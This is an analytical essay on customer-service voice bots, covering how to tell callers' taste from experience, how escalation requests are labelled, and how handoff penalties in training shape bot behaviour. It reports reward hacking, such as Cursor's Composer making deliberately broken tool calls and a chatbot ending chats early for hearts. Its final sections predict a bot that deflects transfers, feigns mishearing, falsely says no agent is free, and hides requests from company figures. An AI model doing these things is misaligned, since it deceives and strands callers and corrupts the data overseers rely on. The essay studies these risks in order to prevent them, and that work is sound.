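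Statements about bots are also a poor guide to behaviour. In February and March 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers about their most recent contact with customer service. Of these, 49% said they would have accepted a chatbot if the company had offered one, but only 7% had dealt with a chatbot or digital assistant. Some of the companies may not have had a chatbot to offer, so the difference doesn't show that people overstate their willingness. But customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside generative AI tool as the company's own chatbot. People who use one machine for help but avoid another probably don't dislike machines in general.

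## How far do a bot's failures, past and present, drive callers to people?

If most callers don't object to machines as such, many of their requests for a person must come from what the bot does on the call or what they expect it to do. The best evidence from real calls is from a large telecoms company that replaced its IVR with a voice bot.

### A telecoms company replaces its phone menu

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, used a company's own data to study the effects of introducing voice-based AI. Customers temporarily spent longer with the machine, and their demand for human service temporarily rose. Complaints fell and stayed lower.

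The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that got the new system with the change in a group that didn't. Suppose requests for a person rose from 30% to 36% of calls in the group with the voice bot, and from 30% to 32% in the group without it. The bot's estimated effect would be 4 percentage points, and the other 2 would be attributed to whatever else was happening at the time, such as a price rise.

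A temporary rise in demand for human agents is easier to explain by unfamiliarity than by a lasting dislike of machines, unless the customers who disliked the bot most stopped calling. Customers who had memorized the old menu had to learn to talk to the new system, and the company may have corrected the bot's worst mistakes early on. A voice bot can also make it easier to ask for a person, because the caller can just say so, but that would have produced a lasting rise.

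In 2020, the same team found no significant rise in demand for human service, both in a working paper, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, and in a conference version, *Effects of Voice-Based AI in Customer Service*. The abstracts don't explain the change, but the later article may have split the results by time. The 2020 versions report only that calls got longer, while the 2023 article reports a temporary increase in the length of the machine's part of the call. If demand were 8% higher in the first of four equal periods and unchanged in the other three, the average rise would be only 2%, which could easily look like chance. The data or the method may also have changed between versions.

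The fall in complaints suggests that customers can ask for people more often even as the service improves. Complaints are a coarse measure, though. Only 0.58% of the 285,106 conversations that Li, Liu and colleagues studied in *Does Customers' Emotion toward Voice-Based Service AI Cause Negative Reactions* (2022) led to one. Those conversations took place at a Chinese telecoms company whose voice bot had replaced its IVR in January 2019. This may be the same company as in the other study, since the two studies share an author.

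Li and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotion in each conversation. They report complaint rates for a sample that kept every conversation that led to a complaint but only about 3% of the others. Correcting for that sampling gives a complaint rate of about 1% after conversations the model classified as negative, 0.6% after neutral ones and 0.02% after positive ones. A company that watched only complaints would therefore miss most of its unhappy callers.

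### What a failure does to the rest of the call

Wang and colleagues also found that speech-recognition failures increased both demand for human service and complaints. This is the most direct evidence that a bot's mistakes make callers want a person. But a bot is more likely to mishear callers with a bad line or an unusual problem, who might have wanted an employee anyway. Comparing calls by the same customer, with and without a failure, would remove lasting differences between customers but not differences in the problems they call about.

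Experience with the bot also helped. For simple requests, complaints fell among both experienced and inexperienced customers. For complex requests, customers appeared to learn from their earlier conversations with the bot, which led to fewer complaints. Complaints also fell more among people who had used the old IVR extensively, perhaps because they were glad to be rid of it or were more used to dealing with machines.

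A failure can also affect what happens after the handoff. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied text chats on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups. One group handled all its chats without the new AI system, while the other supervised the system as it dealt with standard requests. For these requests, the AI substantially lowered customers' ratings but had little effect on how many customers came back about the same issue within seven days.

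Workers who took over because the AI couldn't solve a problem maintained service quality. They did worse when an algorithm passed them a customer who had already expressed frustration. In those chats, they sent fewer messages and did less to look for information or suggest solutions. When workers chose to step in before a customer became too frustrated, quality fell less.

The algorithm or the supervising worker started these handoffs, so the experiment didn't test customers' requests for a person. Alibaba also didn't randomise which chats went wrong or how, and frustrated customers may have had harder problems. But if the same thing happens on the phone, callers who put up with a failing bot until they're angry will get less help from the person who answers, which would give them a good reason to ask sooner next time.

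### Does a bad call teach people to say "agent"?

In Gartner's 2026 survey, only 27% of customers said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Gartner analyst Eric Keller calls this a "leaky bucket" problem because one failure can put customers off even as the chatbot improves.

Many of the other 73% wouldn't have used a chatbot even without a bad experience, since only the 49% mentioned earlier would have accepted one. If the two answers are comparable, a bad experience lowers willingness by 22 percentage points, a little under half of the people who were willing to begin with.

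The survey was about chatbots, which customers can avoid by sending an email or calling. Callers who have given up on a voice bot have to hang up or ask for a person.

A short run of failures can turn into a permanent habit. In the earlier example, trying the bot first saved time only if it succeeded more than 40% of the time. Suppose a caller starts with a belief equivalent to having seen the bot succeed in three calls out of five. If the next three calls all fail, the caller's estimate falls to three out of eight, or 37.5%, and from then on they ask for a person immediately. (Gatekeeper aversion would make them give up even sooner.)

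The caller now can't find out that they're wrong. Even if the company raised the bot's success rate to 85%, this caller would still believe it was 37.5%. Another caller with the same tastes, who had one success in those three calls, would estimate the rate at 50% and keep using the bot. After a year, the company's records would show one habitual escalator and one satisfied user only because one had better luck than the other.

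The consultancy Deloitte similarly argues that the bad reputation of IVRs often comes from outdated experiences and has survived recent improvements. This is an opinion, and Deloitte sells advice on improving such systems.

People can also pick up the habit of asking for a person without having had a bad call themselves. ConsumerAffairs' *Stuck with an AI bot* tells readers to say "agent" or "representative" and then stop talking, because every extra sentence gives the bot new keywords. It suggests phrases as short as "Billing error. Representative." For a similar guide, *The 5 fastest ways to get past AI customer service chatbots*, Caswell (2026) tested popular tricks on companies including Amazon and AT&T.

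Such guides don't show how many callers follow the advice, but those who do make a company's records harder to interpret. They ask for a person before the bot has made any mistake and without explaining what they want. The ConsumerAffairs guide also describes its writer's habit of saying something like "cancel service" instead of "technical support", even when technical support is the reason for the call, because companies hurry to answer customers they might lose. A company that took this at face value would record a call about a broken router as a cancellation request.

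### Two callers with the same record

Suppose Ruth and Omar both ask for a person on every call. Ruth has always preferred talking to people. Omar was happy with the bot until last year, when it misheard his account number three times and then cut him off. The company's log starts in January of this year and contains five calls from each of them, all with a request for a person. The company can't tell from those records that a better bot might win over Omar but not Ruth.

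Economists have long faced the same problem when studying employment. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, examined why people who have experienced something, such as unemployment, are more likely to experience it again. The experience itself may have changed their preferences or opportunities, which Heckman called true state dependence. Or these people may have been different all along in ways that nobody measured, so that their past predicts their future without having caused it, which he called spurious state dependence.

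Heckman illustrated the difference between taste and experience with urns of red and black balls. In a version for phone calls, each caller draws a ball from their own urn before every call, puts it back, and asks for a person if it was red. If requests depend only on taste, the mix of balls varies from caller to caller but never changes. If requests depend on experience, all callers start with the same mix, and the balls they draw change it.

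In a variation on Heckman's example, no log of requests could ever distinguish the two. Start everyone with one red and one black ball and, after each draw, add another ball of the colour drawn. The chance that a caller asks for a person on each of their first three calls is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

The urns might instead never change, with each caller having a fixed chance p of drawing red, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across callers. The chance of three requests in a row is then the average of p³, which is also 1/4. The two explanations give the same probability for every other sequence of requests, so even an endless log from a million callers would fit both equally well.

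Other kinds of experience can be detected from the order of the requests. In Heckman's own version of the urn, drawing a red ball, which here stands for asking for a person, adds red balls, and drawing a black one adds nothing. Suppose each caller starts with one ball of each colour and each red draw adds one red ball. The chance of asking on the first call but not the second is then 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, while the chance of asking only on the second is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If callers' tastes were fixed, the two sequences would be equally common.

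Modern methods also use the order of people's choices. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021), in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, analyse a model that, applied to phone calls, gives the probability that caller i asks for a person on call t as

Λ(a_i + b × y_{t−1}), where Λ(u) = e^u / (1 + e^u)

Here a_i is the caller's lasting preference for a human agent, y_{t−1} is 1 if they asked for one on their previous call and 0 otherwise, and b is the effect of having asked. If b is 1, having asked last time raises the probability from 50% to 73% for a caller whose a_i is 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% for a caller whose a_i is 4. Aguirregabiria and Carro proved that four observations per person can be enough to calculate the average effect, without assuming anything about how preferences vary.

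*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) develops a related method for choices among several options and applies it to households' soft drink purchases. The method also needs at least four observations per person, including the first. It works because reordering a person's choices leaves the total contribution of their tastes unchanged but can change the contribution of habit.

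These methods wouldn't help with Ruth and Omar. Five requests in a row look the same in any order, so callers who ask every time provide no information about b. Omar's bad call also happened before the log began, so the model would treat its effect as part of his taste.

A bigger difficulty is that b measures the effect of having asked for a person, while the company wants to know the effect of the bot's failures. The company could add earlier failures to the model as another variable, but this would violate Dano and colleagues' assumption that people's past choices don't affect such variables. For example, if a caller asks for a person instead of giving an account number, the bot has no chance to mishear the number.

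The models also assume that temporary influences are independent from one call to the next. But a customer who calls three times in a week about the same disputed charge may need a person each time, and the three requests could look like a habit. In a study of married women's employment, Heckman allowed for influences that fade gradually. He found that past work still made current work more likely among women past their childbearing years, but that methods that didn't properly account for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect. A company could likewise exaggerate the effect of past requests if it relied only on the fact that they predict future ones.

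Emadi and Swaminathan (2018) separated lasting differences between callers from the effects of experience, but they studied hang-ups instead of requests for a person. Their call centre study, *Customer Learning in Call Centers from Previous Waiting Experiences*, found that callers' patience depended both on those differences and on how long they expected to wait, which their earlier calls had influenced. *Impact of Callers' History on Abandonment*, apparently an earlier version, explains that a standard regression could show that callers who had abandoned calls before were more likely to do so again, but not whether they disliked waiting more or expected longer waits.

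Emadi and Swaminathan therefore modelled how callers revise their expectations after each wait. They found that new callers underestimated how long they would wait. A similar model could assume that requests for a person depend on what callers believe about the bot's success rate, though it would have little data on callers who never let the bot try.

### Data that could tell taste from experience

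A customer's first call to a company can't reflect past experience with its bot. Suppose 15% of new callers ask for a person during the greeting, and 30% of the same people do so on their fifth call. A fixed preference for people can't explain that increase, although harder problems on later calls might. The 15% also reflects more than preference, because new callers have already dealt with other companies' bots and may have read advice on getting past them.

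A system upgrade provides another comparison, but the overall request rate alone could be misleading. Callers who say "agent" during the greeting won't find out that the bot has improved, so they may keep asking even if they were only avoiding the old one. The company could tell a randomly chosen half of these callers that it has replaced the system. If more of that half than the other start using the bot, at least some of them didn't object to bots in general.

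The company could also compare customers who first called before the upgrade with those who first called after it. Suppose it replaced its bot in January. In June, customers who first called the previous autumn and those who first called in spring would reach the same bot, but only the autumn group would have dealt with the old one. If the autumn group asked for a person during the greeting in 35% of calls and the spring group in 22%, bad experiences with the old bot could explain the gap, but so could other differences between earlier and later customers. The company could check whether a similar gap existed the previous June, when there had been no upgrade.

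Randomising people's early experiences would give the clearest answer. Aguirregabiria and Carro define the effect they want to measure with a similar thought experiment, in which firms enter or stay out of a market at random and a researcher counts how many are active one period later. A company introducing a better bot could send half its new callers to the old bot and half to the new one for a few months, for example by the last digit of their phone number. It would then give everyone the new bot and compare how often the two groups asked for a person. Since chance alone decided who started with the old bot, a lasting difference would show the effect of that early experience.

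To detect a drop from 30% to 27%, the company would need about 3,500 returning callers in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It would also have to track the people who didn't return. If the old bot drove its least patient callers to email or to a competitor, those who called again would be unusually patient, and the comparison would understate the harm.

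## What goes wrong when every request for a person is scored as a failure?

A company that hasn't run such an experiment still has to score its calls, and the simplest rule is to count every request for a person as a failure. Kim used this rule to train a program that detects IVR calls going badly, so that staff can step in before the caller gives up. Kim listed three causes of these requests: the IVR misrecognises the caller's speech, it has no solution for the caller's problem, or the caller doesn't want to talk to a machine. The second may have been common, because people could have several hundred reasons for calling and an IVR handled about ten at most.

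### How a request became a bad call

Kim had about 10,000 calls but no record of which had gone well, so Kim had a program label them by comparing each call with the IVR's specification, which sets out every path a call can take and the points where it can properly end. The program labelled calls that fitted the specification good and the rest bad, including those where the caller hung up halfway. It also labelled calls bad if they had many repeated yes-or-no confirmations, a sign of poor speech recognition.

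A transfer at the caller's request should have passed this test, since the specification allowed it. Kim deliberately scored these calls as failures because the aim was to reduce the time staff spent on the phone. "Bad" therefore meant either that a call had gone wrong or that it had cost the company money. The program labeled about 45% of the calls "bad", but Kim doesn't report how many of those included a request for a person.

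The detector used two simple statistical models of which response tends to follow which, one trained on good calls and the other on bad ones. After each response, it calculated

score = log [P(responses so far | good call) / P(responses so far | bad call)]

and raised an alarm if the score fell below about −1.1. For example, if the good-call model gives a series of responses a probability of 0.002 and the bad-call model gives it 0.01, the score is ln(0.2) ≈ −1.6, so the detector calls for a person.

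The detector matched the label on 83% of test calls, compared with about 55% for always guessing "good". Given the complete call, the same method reached 92.7% and a second one 94.2%. These figures measure how well the programs reproduced Kim's labels, which is easier than finding callers the IVR had failed. The programs used the meanings the IVR assigned to each response. If one of those meanings was a request for a person, a program given the whole call could have taken the label directly from it.

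Kim also removed calls with fewer than three turns or more than 20 as noise. Someone who says "agent" during the greeting and gets a transfer may take only one or two turns, so this step probably dropped many callers who ask for a person from the start. These callers are the least likely to be reacting to a mistake on that call, and the detector would have learned little about them.

The rule did limited harm in Kim's application. An alarm brought in a member of staff, so a caller who had wanted a person all along would have got one sooner. The rule does more harm when a company uses the same label to judge or train a bot.

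### Hang-ups, takeovers and late requests

Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues at AT&T (2002), in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, studied 4,692 calls from real customers to How May I Help You, a phone system that asked an open question and sorted the answers into 15 kinds of task. A staff member monitored every call and could take it over. The researchers instead classed a call as problematic if the customer hung up, the staff member took over, or the system completed a task the customer hadn't asked for. About 33% of the calls met one of these conditions.

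They describe the resulting label as "inherently noisy". A customer may hang up out of frustration or a dislike of automation, or because a child has started crying, and some members of staff will take over sooner than others. But the label also includes calls that ended in the wrong task, which a count of requests for a person would miss. In one call, a customer wanted to know how much they owed, but the system misinterpreted this as a request to place a call and bill it to another number. It asked for the necessary numbers, the customer supplied them, and the system put the call through. Calls that ended in the wrong task made up 108 of the 285 problematic calls in the test set, or 38%.

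Merging hang-ups, staff takeovers and wrong-task calls into one label also affected what a program could learn from it. Using only the first two exchanges, the program flagged 64% of the hang-ups and 59% of the staff takeovers, but only 31% of the calls that ended in the wrong task. When Walker and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls, it flagged 79% of the wrong-task calls but also raised false alarms on 39% of the successful ones.

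Another way to narrow the label is by timing. Telepathy Labs' *BETOLD dataset*, drawn from conversations with an automated appointment-booking system, marks only the hang-ups and user-initiated transfers that happen late in the conversation. This excludes callers who ask for a person at once, but also those the system fails in the first few turns.

Researchers at the same company later decided that these events were too noisy a sign of frustration, since some frustrated users carry on and other users hang up for unrelated reasons. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024), three experts labelled 555 real conversations. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The company's existing detector, which looked for swear words, insults and other openly negative words, raised no false alarms but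 found only 1% of the frustrated conversations. GPT-4o found 96% when given the whole conversation, but about a quarter of its alarms were false.

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also found that users often asked for a human in these conversations, but almost never in a widely used dataset made under controlled conditions. A bot developed on that dataset would have encountered few such requests. The words in a transcript also may not show whether a caller is frustrated. In a clinical call described in *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026), a patient answered "No." twice, 18 turns apart, and annotators labelled only the second answer frustrated.

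### A thousand calls

Suppose a voice bot takes 1,000 calls, and in 200 of them the caller will ask for a person whatever the bot does. The bot fails 15% of the other 800 callers, or 120 people. Of these, 90 ask for a person and 30 hang up. The log contains 290 requests, of which 90 (31%) follow a failure.

Scoring every request as a failure would give a failure rate of 29%, about twice the 15% among callers who tried using the bot. It would also miss the 30 hang-ups.

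Suppose the company improves the bot, and the failure rate falls to 10%. Failures fall by a third, but requests fall only from 290 to 260, about a tenth. If the number of habitual escalators also rises to 280, perhaps because customers have had bad experiences with other companies' bots, requests rise to 334.

| | Original bot | Better bot | Better bot, more habitual escalators |
|---|---|---|---|
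| Habitual escalators | 200 | 200 | 280 |
| Other callers | 800 | 800 | 720 |
| Callers the bot fails | 120 | 80 | 72 |
| Failed callers who ask for a person | 90 | 60 | 54 |
| Failed callers who hang up | 30 | 20 | 18 |
| All requests for a person | 290 | 260 | 334 |
| Requests that follow a failure | 31% | 23% | 16% |

A manager who saw only the total would think the new version was worse and might bring back the old one.

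Running both versions at the same time would prevent this mistake. Contender, the method described earlier for tuning phone lines, sends callers to competing versions at random. (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues (2011), in *Large-scale experiments on data-driven design of commercial spoken dialog systems*, describe it as similar to reinforcement learning.) Each version then gets about the same share of callers who habitually ask for a person, so a difference in request rates must come from the bot or from chance.

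The habitual escalators would still make the improvement harder to detect. The company would need about 3,500 calls to each version to detect a fall in requests from 29% to 26%, using the same statistical standard as in the earlier upgrade experiment. If it could exclude the habitual escalators and count failures directly, it would need about 850 calls to each.

The same noise affects training. If the bot loses one point for each request, it loses 200 points per 1,000 calls because of callers it had no chance to help. This slows training but doesn't bias the bot's behavior as long as nothing the bot does affects whether those callers ask for a person or reach one. Once the bot can avoid the penalty by keeping them on the line, training can teach it to resist transferring them.

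### Treating every request as a preference

A company could make the opposite mistake and assume that callers who ask for a person simply prefer talking to one. In the original 1,000 calls, it would leave out all 290 requests and look at the remaining 710 calls, of which 30 ended in a hang-up. It would calculate a failure rate of about 4%, although the bot failed 15% of the callers who let it try. If that 15% doubled to 30%, the company's figure would rise only to about 10%, because most of the additional callers the bot failed would ask for a person and be left out of the data.

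The company would also lose the information it needs to fix the bot. If the bot often mishears people with a particular accent, those callers will ask for a person more often, and the company will conclude that they prefer human service. Similarly, repeated requests from customers who want to change a delivery address may only mean that the bot has no way to change one, which is Kim's second cause.

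Leaving phone calls out of training can have unexpected results. The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on real users' reactions. At first it discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty instruction to read a file. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to make broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because this let it avoid a negative reward. They fixed this by counting the broken calls as negative examples.

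A voice bot could find a similar way to avoid low scores if its training left out every call in which the caller asked for a person. When a call was going badly, the bot could annoy the caller into asking for a person so that the call would be left out.

### What chatbots have learned from users' reactions

A request for a person is implicit feedback, behaviour that suggests what a user thinks without an explicit rating. Most research on training with such feedback uses text chats with general-purpose assistants, where people rephrase their questions, complain, say thanks or leave. These users usually can't ask for a member of staff, so the results apply to phone calls only by analogy.

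The choice of signal made a large difference in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023). Pang, Roller and colleagues used logs with 3.1 million replies from the social chatbot BlenderBot to train a classifier to predict how a user would respond. For each new reply, the chatbot wrote 20 candidates and used the one the classifier scored highest.

When the classifier predicted only whether the user would reply at all, human judges liked the results no better than the original chatbot's. The share of the chatbot's replies that were controversial rose from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because provocative messages tend to get answers. When the classifier predicted a joyful response of at least five words, the judges preferred the new replies by 9.5 percentage points, and the controversial share fell to 8.5%. Rewarding a voice bot for every caller who stays on the line would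 be closer to rewarding any reply than to rewarding a joyful one.

Positive reactions can also mislead. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart emoji from users of the Meta AI chatbot, then used its predictions as part of the reward for another model. They tested two versions on live traffic, with at least a million prompts for each. Hearts rose by 9.7% when the prediction had a small weight in the reward and by 28% when it had a larger one. Helpfulness scores from a separate model fell by 4% and 16%, respectively.

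Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained chatbot therefore said "bye" more often, in 2.8% of its messages with the larger weight compared with 0.7% before, and sometimes tried to end conversations before the user had finished. Saying "bye" was correlated with satisfaction in the logs but didn't cause it. Similarly, if requests for a person are common in calls about disputed charges, a model trained to predict those requests may give low scores to good answers on that topic.

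It is also hard to tell from a negative reaction what the user objected to. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) first trained two models using only whether a reaction was positive or negative. They trained each model on two collections of chats. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the first collection and to 24.3 with the second. The other model's score hardly changed with the first collection but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with the second.

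Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the replies that had drawn complaints, either after reading the complaint or from scratch, and trained the models on the new versions. With one model and one collection, reading the complaints raised the score on a set of short questions from 6.4 to 6.9 but lowered the WildBench score from 28.0 to 23.4. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

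Faulty labels may explain some of these results. Liu and colleagues automatically labelled reactions as positive, negative or neither, but when they checked the labels, only 55% of the turns in fully annotated conversations were labelled correctly. Correct labels could cause problems too, because some of the praise came from users whose harmful requests the chatbot had agreed to carry out.

Complaints were more useful in *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of the chats it draws on and satisfaction in 5%. The method has the model write a new answer after seeing the complaint, then trains it to prefer that answer to the one the user disliked. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.1. A rival method that used replies users liked as its good examples lowered the score to 37.9.

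That fall may have little to do with user satisfaction, because the replies came from older versions of ChatGPT. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model to copy replies from the same dataset, without selecting the ones users liked, and its score on one benchmark fell by half.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also developed a way to learn from follow-up messages without classifying them as good or bad. The model rereads its own reply with the user's next message in view, and each word of the reply gets a score:

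A = log [P(word | conversation and next message) / P(word | conversation)]

Suppose a customer asks for the total on a bill, the bot starts listing charges, and the customer says, "I only asked for the total." If the model gives the first word of the list a probability of 0.6 without that message as input and 0.06 with it, the word's score is ln(0.06/0.6) ≈ −2.3, and training makes the word less likely in similar conversations.

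With about 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback, this improved an 8-billion-parameter model on all five measures. A smaller model improved on two but lost 1.2 points on difficult maths and coding problems. With randomly chosen conversations, the larger model improved less and lost 0.6 points on the same kind of problems.

When the next message had nothing to do with the reply, the scores were close to zero. This could be useful for voice bots, because when a caller habitually asks for an agent, the request is unrelated to the bot's last answer and ideally wouldn't change it. But Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test requests for a person, and a model might still treat "agent" as a complaint about its last answer. Even if a caller the bot had failed did mean it as a complaint, "agent" is much less informative than "I only asked for the total."

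Users who don't complain can damage training more than complaining users. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work on simulated tasks by day and retrained them each night on the attempts a judge accepted as successes. On a shopping task, one version of the judge counted polite ways of giving up, such as thanking the assistant for trying, as successes. Three of the five models trained with it collapsed after learning from those failures on the first night. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of the five models trained with that version stayed close to the best achievable result for two weeks, but they lost that advantage by day 60, apparently because clear verdicts were scarce.

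Across 97 of these two-week runs, the models that had learned from the largest share of failures usually ended up worst (a rank correlation of −0.81). The models were very small and the users were simulated, so a voice bot built on a larger model might be less affected by bad labels.

In simulated customer service, the judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the bot had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. The customers saw only the conversation, so they didn't know whether the bot had done what they asked. The AT&T customer who asked about a bill and ended up placing a call may not have known either. A company that counts every call without a request for a person as a success would train its bot on calls like these.

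## Why does penalising escalation teach a bot to resist handing over?

A company can avoid all these labelling mistakes and still subtract points for every handoff, because employees' time costs money. A bot can then lose fewer points either by solving more problems, so that fewer callers need a person, or by making a person harder to reach. Whether making a person harder to reach raises the bot's total score depends on what else the reward includes.

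### The incentive in one formula

Suppose a caller asks for a person, and the bot can either transfer the call or deflect the request. A transfer costs c points. A deflection can end in three ways:

- With probability s, the bot goes on to solve the problem and earns v.
- With probability h, the caller hangs up, which costs a.
- With probability r, the caller asks again and the bot transfers the call, which costs c plus d for the delay.

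The three probabilities add up to 1, so the average scores are

transfer: −c

deflection: s × v − h × a − r × (c + d)

Deflection therefore scores higher than transfer when

s(v + c) + h(c − a) > r × d

If the bot deflects a request and then solves the problem, it earns v and avoids the handoff penalty c. If the caller hangs up, the bot still avoids c, so it scores higher than it would by handing over whenever the hang-up penalty a is smaller than c. Only the penalty for delay always counts against deflecting.

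If training does not penalise hang-ups or delay, the condition becomes s(v + c) + h × c > 0, which holds unless every caller asks again. A bot that could not solve the problem would still gain by deflecting, as long as some callers hung up.

The table works this through for two callers, with v and c both set to 1. The probabilities are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Habitual escalator | Failed caller |
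|---|---|---|
| Bot solves the problem (s) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Caller hangs up (h) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Caller asks again (r) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Score for transferring at once | −1 | −1 |
| Score for deflecting if a = 0 and d = 0 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Score for deflecting if a = 2 and d = 0.5 | −0.63 | −1.60 |

With no penalty for hang-ups or delay, the bot scores higher by deflecting both callers, even though that solves the failed caller's problem only one time in 20. With the penalties in the last row, it scores higher by transferring the failed caller immediately while still deflecting the habitual escalator.

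With d at 0.5, any value of a between about 0.7 and 3.5 produces this split. Penalising delay alone works badly. If hang-ups carry no penalty, d has to exceed 1.1 before the bot transfers the failed caller at once, so the penalty for a delay would have to be larger than the penalty for the handoff itself.

Companies can estimate c from their payroll, but a is much harder to estimate. McDougall told CX Dive that businesses usually can't prove that one bad call lost them a customer. If a company therefore leaves hang-ups out of the reward, it trains the bot as if hang-ups cost nothing.

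Some of the apparent saving from hang-ups also disappears later, when callers ring back and reach a person. If everyone who hangs up does this, each hang-up costs the company at least c. A reward computed one call at a time won't link that cost to the first call, because the handoff happens on a later one.

### How training would arrive at this

Training can compare several attempts at the same call and favour the ones that score above average, as in the SpeechGym experiment described earlier, so the bot doesn't have to work out the formula.

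Suppose the bot makes four attempts at a call from someone it has failed to help, with no penalty for hang-ups or delay. In two attempts it transfers the call and scores −1. In the other two it asks another question, the caller hangs up without getting help, and the bot scores 0. The average score is −0.5, so training makes the extra question more likely and the transfer less likely.

The formula also assumes that the bot transfers the caller on the second request, but a bot that gains by deflecting the first request may gain by deflecting the next. If the probabilities stay the same after each request and a and d are zero, a bot that never transfers anyone scores s × v / (1 − r) on average. That comes to 0.62 for the habitual escalator and 0.10 for the failed caller, both higher than the scores for deflecting once. Nine out of ten failed callers would eventually hang up. Real callers would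 probably get angrier and give up sooner, but this wouldn't train the bot to stop deflecting if hang-ups carried no penalty.

Discounting, a common practice in reinforcement learning, gives the bot another reason to stall because it makes later rewards and penalties count for less. If each turn reduces their weight by 5%, a handoff penalty of 1 counts as only 0.77 when it comes five turns later. The bot then gains by stalling even if every caller eventually reaches a person. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trained AI agents with a penalty each time they consulted a stronger model, avoided discounting because it would have pushed the agents towards consulting later.

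Sensible penalties can also fail if the bot can't tell habitual escalators from callers it has failed. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, habitual escalators made 200 requests for a person and failed callers made 90. With a = 2 and d = 0.5, deflecting all 290 requests scores −0.93 per request on average, slightly better than −1 for transferring them all, so the bot would deflect the failed callers too. Transferring everyone immediately scores better only when failed callers make more than about 38% of the requests.

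### What resistance could sound like

Training can only strengthen what the bot already does at least occasionally, so resistance is likely to begin with ordinary phrases that are sometimes useful.

The least noticeable way for a bot to resist handing over is to stop mentioning that a person is available. Some callers will then never ask, so the bot doesn't have to choose between transferring and deflecting them.

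Repeated questions are harder to judge. Asking why someone is calling can help the bot solve the problem or choose the right department. A fourth question may mainly make the caller hang up, but if hang-ups carry no penalty, training will reinforce that question too.

The bot could also feign mishearing by saying something like "Sorry, I didn't catch that". Voice bots need this phrase for bad lines and background noise, so it will come up often in training. If the software then records the turn as unrecognised speech, the request also disappears from the company's figures. Feigning here means that the bot's words don't match what the software recognised, which doesn't require any intention to deceive.

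The bot might also claim that no human agent is free. Callers who believe this have little reason to ask again, and many will hang up. The bot could make the claim without access to staffing data, or despite data showing that an agent is available. Exaggerating the wait or promising a callback that nobody has scheduled would have much the same effect.

Companies also deliberately put obstacles in callers' way, such as the "speed bumps" that McDougall described. A caller can't tell whether the company designed an obstacle or the bot learned it in training.

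The company can find a designed obstacle in the menu or the script and remove it. An obstacle the bot learned in training isn't written down anywhere, so someone has to notice it in recordings or transcripts, and it may change when the company retrains the bot.

### Has any bot learned to do this?

No published experiment appears to have trained a voice bot with a penalty for each handoff and then looked for these tactics, so the prediction is an inference. Several experiments have tested parts of it, mostly outside customer service.

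Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, studied simulated household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. A small model carried out the task, while a second model decided at each step whether to call in a stronger model. Success earned 1 point and each call for help incurred a fixed penalty. For three different penalties, the researchers calculated when asking for help was worthwhile and trained the second model to act accordingly.

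| Cost of help | Harder tasks: calls for help per task | Harder tasks: success | Simpler tasks: calls for help per task | Simpler tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 47.5% | 1.2 | 47.5% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 62.5% | 1.6 | 60.0% |
| Low | 2.2 | 60.0% | 2.9 | 64.9% |

The small model succeeded in 30% of the harder tasks without help and 67.5% with help at every step. The medium penalty kept most of that gain with one call per task (62.5% success), while the high penalty lost about half of it (47.5%). There were only 40 test tasks of each kind, so the difference between the two penalties is six tasks.

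*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. The models were trained to control robots that could ask about ambiguous instructions, with a penalty for each question beyond a set limit. Success rates rose as that limit increased.

Both experiments support the first step of the argument, that a system penalised more heavily for getting help uses less of it, and sometimes does worse at the task as a result. They can't show resistance to handing over, because nobody in them asked for a person and was refused or delayed.

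There is also evidence that a support bot can learn an unintended way to earn its reward. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a simulated telecoms helpdesk, where it could make progress by using its own tools or by guiding the user through the repair. Under an ordinary training method, most of the early gains came from having the user do the work, because that was easier. The reward did not penalise handoffs, but the result shows that training can favour whatever raises the score most easily, even when the designers wanted something else.

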